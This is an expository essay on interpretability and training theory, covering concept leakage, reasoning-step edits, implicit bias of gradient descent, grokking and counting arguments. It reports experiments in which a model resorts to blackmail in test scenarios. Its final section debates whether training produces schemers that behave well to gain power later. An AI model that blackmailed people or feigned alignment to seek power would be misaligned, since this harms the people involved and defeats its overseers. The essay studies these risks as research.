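The scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained such a model to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which gives no information about parity. Accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The scores were probabilities that depended on how much each image looked like a 4 or a 5, and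 the part that predicted parity had learned to use this. The leak occurred even though the researchers trained the concept part first, without reference to the parity task.

In a second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, but the model had only two of them. A network given the true values of those two ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The bottleneck model, whose two parts were trained together, reached 99.9%, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the missing concept.

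Changing scores like these can change the prediction, even though the model does not use the score for "is a 4" as a statement about fours. Checking only whether the prediction changes therefore does not show whether the model uses a score according to its label.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage as

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

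where $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat C_i$ is the model's representation of it, $Y$ is the label, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper argues that some leakage is benign. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that may use nothing else will often be inaccurate. The proposed standard is that the model should still respond properly when a person sets the concepts to their true values.

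This standard seems reasonable for someone who wants to correct the model, but weaker for someone who wants to learn from the scores why the model made a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. But a model without leakage would at least base its predictions on the concepts it names, even if those predictions were less accurate.

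How much a model leaks depends on its design. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about an image or its class, and then retrains the model. The paper's own model type showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier type that passes continuous scores to its classifier leaked strongly.

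### Edits can change the mechanism

A model trained only on consistent examples has never seen 2×9−19 followed by 30−19, so its training does not determine how it responds to the edit. Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining "stepwise" partly by behaviour on contradictory pairs. But an overseer wants to know what happens on ordinary runs, and has to assume that the model performs the same computation there as on contradictory pairs.

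Macar and colleagues tested how much unnatural edits matter. They used scenarios in which a model might resort to blackmail, and inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into its reasoning. Sentences that the researchers wrote, or took from other reasoning, had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with the intended meaning that were sampled from the model at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail completely. So a small effect from a handwritten edit is weak evidence that a model ignores its reasoning.

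Sampling works only if the model sometimes writes something different. A well-trained modulo-97 model writes 18−19 almost every time, so there would be little to compare.

A further worry is that an edit can change which mechanism runs. Kang and colleagues suspected that GPT-OSS-20B detects an altered number and then relies on it less. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other, unedited problems and forced it to use those patterns while it processed an edited step. The model then gave the answer the edit implied 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% without forced patterns. Forcing alone does not seem to explain the rise, because the rate was only 14.7% when the forced patterns came from edited runs.

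This is fairly good evidence that ordinary editing can understate how much a model relies on a step. But the result concerns one step in simple addition, and the effect was mostly weaker at other steps. Forcing the patterns is also an intervention, so 73.3% may not be the true rate either.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

Another difficulty with steps inside the network is that more than one explanation can pass the same causal test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output.

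In one network, researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units where swapping activations had exactly the effects that an algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

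The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, so networks that perform more tasks may be less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ from their toy networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the ambiguity should disappear in larger models.

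An explanation that predicts what the network will do and helps people control it may not need to be unique, but only if the competing explanations agree in practice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how to carry out a circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

The objection is weaker against tests of written steps. Whether a model is stepwise depends only on how its answers change with the prompt and steps, which experimenters can observe without choosing a circuit. If a step exists only in the activations, they first have to decide where it is, and several places may pass the test.

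## How gradient descent settles on one solution

A stepwise model and a skip-step model fit consistent training data equally well. A linear model with two redundant inputs has the same ambiguity, and is simple enough that we can work out by hand which solution training will reach.

### Two features that carry the same information

Suppose a model outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and trains on a single example, with input (1, 1) and target 1. Its loss is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, so every pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero loss. Both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) fit the example, but on the new input (0, 1) the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.2.

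Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta(w_1,w_2)=-\eta\,(w_1+w_2-1)\,(1,1)$$

As in the earlier toy network with a single input, both weights change by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. Training from (0, 0) therefore ends at (0.5, 0.5), and training from (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2).

The same reasoning works for any linear model with squared loss. The gradient on each example is a multiple of that example's features, so the total change in the weights is a weighted sum of the training inputs and stays in their span. Movement perpendicular to that span would take the weights further from the start without changing any training output. If gradient descent reaches zero loss, it therefore ends at the solution closest to its starting point. When it starts from zero, this is the solution with the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squared weights). Gunasekar,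 Woodworth and colleagues (2017) use this argument in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* to introduce a harder problem. The order of the examples doesn't affect the endpoint, so a random seed that only shuffled the data would make no difference here.

Now suppose someone records the second feature in feet instead of yards, so that the example becomes (1, 3). The updates are now multiples of (1, 3). From zero, the weights end at (0.1, 0.3), because $0.1\times1+0.3\times3=1$. The second feature contributes 90 percent of the output. The factor of three appears in both the feature and its weight, so a feature $s$ times as large as another contributes $s^2$ times as much.

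The two features carry the same information as before. But if an experimenter sets the first one to zero, the output falls only to 0.9, while setting the second to zero brings it down to 0.1. The experimenter would rightly conclude that the output depends mostly on the second feature. The scale of the features and the starting point determined this, not the loss, since the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1/3) fit equally well. If the weights start at (0.6, 0), training on the same example ends at (0.64, 0.12), and the first feature contributes 64 percent of the output.

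The choice of optimizer also affects which solution training reaches. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which developers commonly use for language models, divide each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. In this example the division cancels the factor of three, so both weights move equally from zero and end at (0.25, 0.25), and the second feature contributes 75 percent of the output.

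By analogy, a network might rely mostly on whichever input its internals represent at the larger scale, the prompt or the written step. The analogy is only suggestive, because training a deep network also changes the scale of its representations. In the linear model, gradient descent usually ends with a mixture of the two inputs, so there is no reason to expect a purely stepwise or purely skip-step model by default.

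### Classification and the widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a different kind of loss, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the model's output multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1). This loss approaches zero as $u$ grows but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. Only the direction of the weights affects which class the model predicts.

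Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to that direction. They assume a linear model and data that some set of weights classifies perfectly. The loss must be smooth, decrease to zero and have an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, and the step size must be constant and sufficiently small. Then, from any starting point,

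$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_n\,w^\top x_n\ge1\text{ for all }n$$

where $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the features and label of example $n$, and $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The vector $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. It wins because the exponential tail makes well-classified examples count for almost nothing in the gradient. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary.

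In this setting the starting weights eventually stop mattering, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the training example is (1, 3) with a positive label, and the weights start at (0.6, 0). Training moves them along $(0.6,0)+c\,(1,3)$, with $c$ increasing. When the output is 1, the second feature contributes 36 percent of it, as it did under squared loss. When the loss has fallen to about 0.000025, the share is 85 percent, and it keeps rising toward 90 percent without ever reaching it. For almost every dataset, the error in the weights' direction shrinks like $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold, but the error in direction only halves. A developer who stops training once the loss is negligible may therefore have a model whose reliance on each feature still depends on its starting weights.

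Soudry and colleagues note that Adam changes the bias. The theorem also does not apply directly to language models, which are nonlinear and cannot predict every token correctly. Simon and colleagues report that researchers have since proved related max-margin results for some nonlinear networks.

### Lazy and feature-learning networks

A deep network differs from these linear models because its parameters multiply one another. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied perhaps the simplest model with this property. It is still linear in its inputs, but each coefficient is a difference of two squares, $\beta_i=w_{+,i}^2-w_{-,i}^2$, and every $w$ starts at the same value $\alpha$. If training uses squared loss and infinitesimal steps, and fits the data exactly, then it ends at the solution that minimises

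$$Q_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac z2\right)$$

For large $\alpha$, this amounts to minimising the sum of squared coefficients, as in the ordinary linear model. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it amounts to minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero.

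On the example (1, 3), a model that starts at $\alpha=1$ ends very close to (0.1, 0.3), with 90 percent of the output from the larger feature. That share is about 97 percent at $\alpha=0.1$ and over 99 percent at $\alpha=0.01$. This happens because each $w$ grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to the size of its feature. When the weights start very small, the weight on the larger feature grows much larger than the other before the model fits the example and growth stops. Smaller initial weights can therefore produce a model that relies almost entirely on one input instead of using both.

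The two extremes also exist in deep networks. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting parameters $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

In the lazy regime, training recombines features that were present at the start, and the smallest-norm argument applies to the change in the parameters. In the feature-learning or "rich" regime, the network's internal representations change to suit the data. Larger initial weights, or a larger multiplier on the network's output, push training towards the lazy regime.

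Simon and colleagues illustrate this by reproducing an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the 200 units grew and clustered around the directions of the three units they were imitating. With a multiplier of 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell.

A lazy network can hardly develop a new internal representation of an intermediate step, so any such step an overseer finds inside it would mostly reflect the starting parameters. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is close to lazy. If so, how much a fine-tuned model uses its written reasoning may depend a good deal on what it learned in pretraining.

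### Learning one component at a time

Small initial weights also produce a preference for simple solutions in matrix factorization. A table of film ratings, for example, might have a row for each person and a column for each film, with most entries missing. The rank of the table is the number of independent patterns in it. In a table of rank 1, everyone's ratings are multiples of a single list. A model that represents the table as a product of two full-sized matrices can fit the known ratings with tables of many different ranks.

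Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent started near zero finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the strengths of its patterns). They studied symmetric matrices $X=UU^\top$ and proved the conjecture when the matrices that define the measurements commute, meaning the order of multiplication does not matter. The proof assumes infinitesimal steps, a starting point that is a multiple of the identity matrix shrinking toward zero, and a limiting solution that fits the data exactly.

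Later work found that rank describes the bias better than nuclear norm does. In the experiments of *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), factorized models consistently recovered low-rank tables better than nuclear-norm minimisation did when few entries were known. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) then gave a counterexample to the conjecture, a 4×4 matrix with six known entries. Both a rank-2 matrix with a nuclear norm of 400 and a rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002 fit these entries. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, started infinitesimally close to zero, converges to the rank-1 matrix.

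The reason is easiest to see when every entry of the target matrix is known. If the model starts at a small multiple of the identity, its strength $\sigma_i$ along the target's $i$-th component, whose true strength is $\mu_i$, follows

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}=2\sigma_i(\mu_i-\sigma_i)$$

Each component stays near zero until about time $\log(1/\alpha)/(2\mu_i)$, where $\alpha$ is its starting strength and $\mu_i$ is its true strength, and then rises quickly to $\mu_i$. If the true strengths are 4 and 1 and both components start at one millionth, they rise at about times 1.7 and 6.9. Between those times, the model is almost exactly rank 1.

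Li and colleagues proved a similar result for matrices with most entries missing. If the first rank-1 matrix that this greedy process reaches already minimises the loss, training from an infinitesimally small starting point converges to it. The theorem assumes infinitesimal steps and a loss that is a smooth, convex and analytic function of the matrix. It also assumes that one direction of initial growth is strictly the fastest, that the starting point is not orthogonal to that direction, and that the rank-1 path stays bounded. Under further technical conditions, training adds components one at a time until the matrix fits. With three or more factors, the preference for low rank depends less on how small the starting point is, so it should be more common at practical initialisation scales.

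*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes some matrix-completion problems in which, with probability at least one half over the random start, every norm of the solution grows towards infinity while its rank falls towards the minimum. So gradient descent does not always lead to small weights, even in models this simple.

### Noise and flat regions

A region of parameter space is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Noise can lead training towards such regions. One example is the loss $L(x,y)=\tfrac12h(y)x^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are two weights and $h$ is always positive. The points with $x=0$ all have zero loss and form the floor of a valley, and $h(y)$ is the steepness of its walls. The gradient along the floor is $\tfrac12h'(y)x^2$, which is zero at $x=0$, so gradient descent stops once it reaches the floor. But if noise keeps pushing $x$ away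 from zero, $x^2$ is positive on average, and $y$ drifts to where the valley is wider.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a general version for stochastic gradient descent in which the experimenter randomly adds $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to the targets at every step. With high probability, training comes close to a stationary point of

$$L(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}$$

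where $B$ is the batch size. For small learning rates, $R$ is about a quarter of the total curvature, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. The proof requires a smooth model, a learning rate below the stability limit, a start close to zero loss, and a condition that rules out regions where the loss is too flat to guide training. A stationary point is a place where the slope is zero, so the theorem does not guarantee the flattest solution.

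The drift also continues only if the noise persists. Ordinary mini-batch noise disappears where every example has zero loss, because every gradient there is zero, and training stops moving. Language models never reach zero loss, so their noise does not vanish this way, but the theorem does not cover them. The drift is also slow, because according to *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), training with a tiny learning rate $\eta$ takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps to reach the valley floor and $1/\eta^2$ steps to move along it.

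Flatness and small initial weights can favour opposite solutions. In the squared-weight model with features (1, 3), the total curvature at zero loss is at least $4\beta_1+36\beta_2$ for nonnegative coefficients. Since $\beta_1+3\beta_2=1$, this bound equals $4+24\beta_2$, which is smallest at (1, 0). The flattest solution uses only the smaller feature, because a small change in its weight disturbs the output less. Training from very small initial weights leads to the solution that uses only the larger feature. Which feature the model ends up using could therefore depend on how long noisy training continues.

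### Evidence from deep networks

Training can produce a similar drift without any random noise. On the one-dimensional loss $\tfrac12Sx^2$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta S$. If the curvature $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$, then $x$ changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) reports that in real networks the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches $2/\eta$, and the weights then start to oscillate across the valley. As in the two-weight example, the oscillation moves the weights towards lower curvature, which shrinks the oscillation. The curvature then hovers around $2/\eta$. In one image transformer trained with a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature reached this limit, 200, around step 2,900.

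Cohen and colleagues derived an equation for the average path through these oscillations. It accurately predicted long stretches of training for several architectures, both for plain gradient descent and for RMSProp, an adaptive optimizer closely related to Adam. This is unusually good evidence that a theory of the optimizer's bias can hold outside toy models. But the derivation is informal, and in their experiments they computed each gradient from the whole dataset, unlike developers of large models.

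*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that early in stochastic training, the weights repeatedly escape from sharp valleys before "freezing" into one basin. Stronger noise delays the freezing and makes training more likely to end in a flat minimum.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the bias instead of deriving it. They assume that the trained weights minimise the loss plus some unknown penalty. The gradients of the loss and the penalty must then cancel, so the penalty's gradient is the negative of the loss's gradient. The method recovered penalties that the researchers had added to deep networks, at least when the penalties were neither very weak nor very strong. It also reproduced the known effect of stopping a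 linear regression early.

The results were less clear for dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. Theory for linear models suggests that dropout acts like a penalty on squared weights. In classifiers of handwritten digits, a simple version of such a penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. Rudoler and colleagues retrained the networks with the fitted penalty in place of dropout, but this did not recover the original test performance. Intuitions from linear models can evidently fail even in fairly small networks.

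The method also seems to miss how training selects among solutions with exactly equal loss. In the two-feature example, the gradient of the loss is zero at (0.5, 0.5), so the estimated penalty would be zero too. Yet gradient descent reached the smallest-norm solution just by descending the loss from its starting point.

### Functions and circuits

Most of these theorems cover linear or shallow models and describe which function a model learns. They usually do not distinguish between circuits that compute the same function. In matrix factorization, for example, they describe the low-rank product $UU^\top$, which many different matrices $U$ can produce.

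Flatness is a partial exception because it depends on the weights. Suppose a model outputs $uvx$ and trains on the input 1 with target 1. The weights $(u, v) = (1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$ compute the same function, but the total curvature is 2 for the first pair and about 10,000 for the second. None of these results links flatness to whether a network computes an intermediate value that a person could read. Simon and colleagues list the effect of curvature on learned features as an open problem. They also consider it unknown whether deep networks in general minimize any precise measure of complexity, and whether the circuits that interpretability researchers find would follow from such a measure. Weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, has a clearer role in the choice between memorizing and generalizing circuits.

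The theory is more promising for stepwise and skip-step models. They compute different functions of the prompt and the written step, so results about which function training selects could in principle apply to them. Using the two-feature result, though, would require defining the "size" of a written step inside a transformer and showing that this size stays fixed enough during training to predict which route the model learns.

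## Simplicity and the number of ways to build a solution

The results on gradient descent follow the path the weights take during training. Another approach is to ignore the path and count the parameter settings that produce each solution. If far more settings produce one function than another, training may be more likely to reach the first, even when both fit the data perfectly.

### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

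In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) examined this without training any networks. They used a network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers set its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

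The $r$-th most common function had a probability of roughly $1/(89r)$. By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1% of random networks. If all functions were equally likely, probably none would have appeared twice in the ten billion samples. The formula also implies that probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude, but most of this range is extrapolated, because ten billion samples are too few to measure such small probabilities.

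The common functions were also simple. To measure this, the researchers wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for strings that a compression program could shorten a lot. The results fitted a bound from algorithmic information theory,

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights give the function $f$, $K(f)$ is its complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

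This does not show that the bias towards simple functions is why trained networks do well on new inputs. To test that, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened the bias in networks with a particular activation function by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution (standard deviation 8 instead of 1). They trained networks with the stronger and weaker bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no training errors. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and picking one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. When the target function was simple, the networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on those other inputs. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

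Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions together still had most of the probability. With the strong bias, each function's probability roughly halves with each extra bit, which cancels the growth in their number.

Mingard and colleagues also used these random-network probabilities to predict, fairly accurately, how complex the functions found by stochastic gradient descent would be. This is good evidence that volume in parameter space matters for trained networks too, at least small ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports similar patterns in larger networks trained on images, for which the researchers could not calculate the full prediction. In that version,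 they also acknowledge that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more general way to measure volume. It considers how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the standard for "nearly optimal" gets stricter. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameters near a solution whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives its behaviour as $\epsilon$ approaches zero:

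$$V(\epsilon)\propto \epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and its multiplicity $m$ makes a smaller correction. A low $\lambda$ means the volume shrinks slowly, so comparatively many nearby settings work almost as well as the best one.

For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$. For an ordinary statistical model in which the data determine all $d$ parameters, $\lambda=d/2$. In neural networks it can be lower. The two-weight network with loss $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$ has a line of perfect solutions, and the nearly optimal settings form a strip around that line whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. Its $\lambda$ is therefore 1/2 instead of 1. Rescaling the weights can change the curvature but not $\lambda$, so the settings (1, 1) and (100,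 0.01) of the earlier model $uvx$ both have $\lambda=1/2$.

The learning coefficient matters for a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over parameters (the prior) and updates it on the data to get another distribution (the posterior). The free energy $F$ of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the weight that the region receives after this update, so regions with lower free energy are more probable. Watanabe's formula for it is approximately

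$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average loss per example at the best parameters in the region, $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient there, and the logarithm is natural. The loss has to be the negative log-probability of the correct output, as it is for language models. The formula leaves out a term in $\log\log n$ and terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. The prior affects only the bounded terms, which *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes can be significant when $n$ is small.

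Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but one has $\lambda=2$ and the other $\lambda=5$. With 10,000 examples, their free energies differ by $3\log 10{,}000\approx27.6$, so the odds are about $10^{12}$ to 1 in favour of the simpler solution.

Suppose the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.001 per example. At 10,000 examples this lowers its free energy by only 10, and the simpler solution is still about 45 million times more probable. The two are about equally probable near 31,000 examples, where $0.001n=3\log n$. At 50,000, the complex solution is about 40 million times more probable. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes such changes as "jumps" of the posterior from one region to another at critical values of $n$. With enough data, even a small advantage in loss therefore outweighs the difference in complexity, but if the losses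 are exactly equal, more data only strengthens the preference for the lower $\lambda$.

These odds describe a Bayesian posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Applying the odds to a trained network assumes that gradient descent finds solutions in roughly the proportions the posterior gives them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes whether the theory predicts what gradient descent selects as a central open question. The random-network experiments are encouraging on this point, but Mingard and colleagues recorded each function when the network first reached zero training error, and in some networks the solution changes completely after that.

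### Grokking and circuit efficiency

In grokking, a network first fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new examples, then becomes accurate on them after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between two kinds of circuit inside the network, one that memorises the training examples and one that computes the general rule.

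Their explanation relies on weight decay, the explicit penalty on large weights, which here adds $\alpha/2$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss $L$. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can still reduce $L$ by becoming more confident. This requires larger logits, the scores it gives possible answers before converting them to probabilities. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights.

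Suppose the memorising circuit needs squared weights totalling 400 to reach a given level of confidence, and the generalising circuit needs 100. With $\alpha=0.001$, the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Both circuits have the same $L$, but training can lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. If the generalising circuit takes longer to learn, the network memorises first and switches later. In a simple simulation by Varma and colleagues, test performance never improved if the generalising circuit was less efficient. If both circuits were equally quick to learn, test performance improved immediately, without the delay that defines grokking.

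The generalising circuit should be more efficient only when there is enough data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows, whereas a general rule already covers new examples. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. The strength of weight decay should not affect this size, because it scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

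Varma and colleagues tested these ideas mainly on small transformers that learned addition modulo 113:

- To measure efficiency, they trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on datasets large enough that nearly all of the output came from the general rule. For the same logits, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the generalising networks did not.
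- They predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would lose it if it continued training on too few examples. This happened, and they called it "ungrokking". Test accuracy fell sharply to near zero once the remaining dataset was below a certain size.
- That size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.
- Near the critical size, they expected that some networks might keep a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy, although the theory did not strictly require this.

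Ungrokking is probably the strongest evidence here. The network already had a circuit for the rule, and the rule fitted all the remaining examples, yet training replaced the circuit with memorisation.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking also happens without weight decay. They suggest that some implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar effect. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalised without weight decay while their total weight norm kept rising, and rejects the view that the norm has to fall. This is a serious problem for any account in which shrinking weights cause grokking. It seems less of a problem for the idea of efficiency, which compares the norms of two circuits that produce the same logits, since the logits may have been growing too.

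The effects of removing weight decay also vary. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay eventually lost its ability to generalise, while one trained with a small amount did not. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), a network that had already grokked a bracket-matching task lost only 0.009 in accuracy when the researchers turned weight decay off. That paper concludes that weight decay drives compression after grokking rather than generalisation. But the experiment started after the network had learned the rule, so it cannot show whether weight decay helped the network learn it.

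Researchers understand less about when grokking happens than about which circuit the network ends up using. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) attributes most of the difference in speed between transformers and simpler networks to the optimizer and regularization, not the architecture. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tries to predict the network size at which grokking begins, using the times networks take to memorise and to generalise. When the researchers varied weight decay, they could make this comparison for only 19 of 42 combinations, and the prediction was no better than one based only on the modulus and the weight decay.

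Circuit efficiency might also affect whether a model uses its written steps. Weight decay should favour whichever method gives confident answers with smaller weights, and simplicity may favour using the written step because it already contains part of the calculation. But Varma and colleagues caution that a realistic model contains many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, so it may not have two competing circuits that differ so clearly.

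### The counting argument and its critics

Some arguments about AI risk also depend on the number of possible solutions. They hold that most solutions that fit the training data have some unwanted property, and conclude that training will probably find one of those. The best-known version concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training as a strategy for gaining power later. Joe Carlsmith sets it out in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), roughly as follows:

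1. To score well in training, a model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, it has to want the coins, the reward itself, or something closely correlated with them.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training helps it gain the power to pursue that goal later. This assumes that scheming would work.
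3. There are therefore more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the step from 3 to 4 because it seems to require that training is about equally likely to select any individual model that scores well, and the differences between schemers and other models might matter to gradient descent. Even a very large numerical advantage could be easy to overcome. If there were $2^{100}$ schemers for every non-schemer, and each step of gradient descent could halve the number of remaining candidates, 100 extra steps would offset this advantage, and large training runs have far more steps than that.

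Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids them. He admits this version is informal and unprincipled.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will always overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions give the right answer to all 992. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly all the other problems, but the trained network generalised. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and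 do no better than chance on new data, so an inability to represent the bad functions does not explain this result.

Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The results depend on how one divides the possibilities, so dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give any event a 50% chance. They apply the same objection to the hazy version of the counting argument, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

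The random-network experiments support the objection to counting functions, because they show that some functions occupy vastly more of parameter space than others. Counting also gives no reason to expect a stepwise model over a skip-step one, because exactly one function is perfectly stepwise on every pair of prompt and step, and exactly one is perfectly skip-step. It predicts neither kind of model, because nearly all the other functions that fit the consistent examples give arbitrary answers when the step contradicts the prompt.

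Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, responded that the counting argument should count programs rather than functions, including any unused space after a program's essential code. A short program leaves more bits free, so it accounts for a larger share of all long bit strings. By this count, a simple rule is more likely than memorisation, as it is in practice.

Hubinger's version can still favour schemers. Suppose the simplest aligned goal takes 20 bits to specify, while a deceptive model needs 12 bits to specify that it has some long-term goal and another 15 to specify which one. Any particular deceptive goal then takes 27 bits, so it is less likely than the aligned goal. But if all $2^{15}$ ways of filling in the last 15 bits give a deceptive model, together they make up $2^{-12}$ of all strings, against $2^{-20}$ for the aligned goal, and deceptive models would be 256 times as common.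 This conclusion requires that specifying "some long-term goal" take fewer bits than specifying the aligned goal, and Hubinger accepts that critics could dispute this. Belrose answered that weighting programs by length is a substantive assumption, and that nothing shows neural networks follow it.

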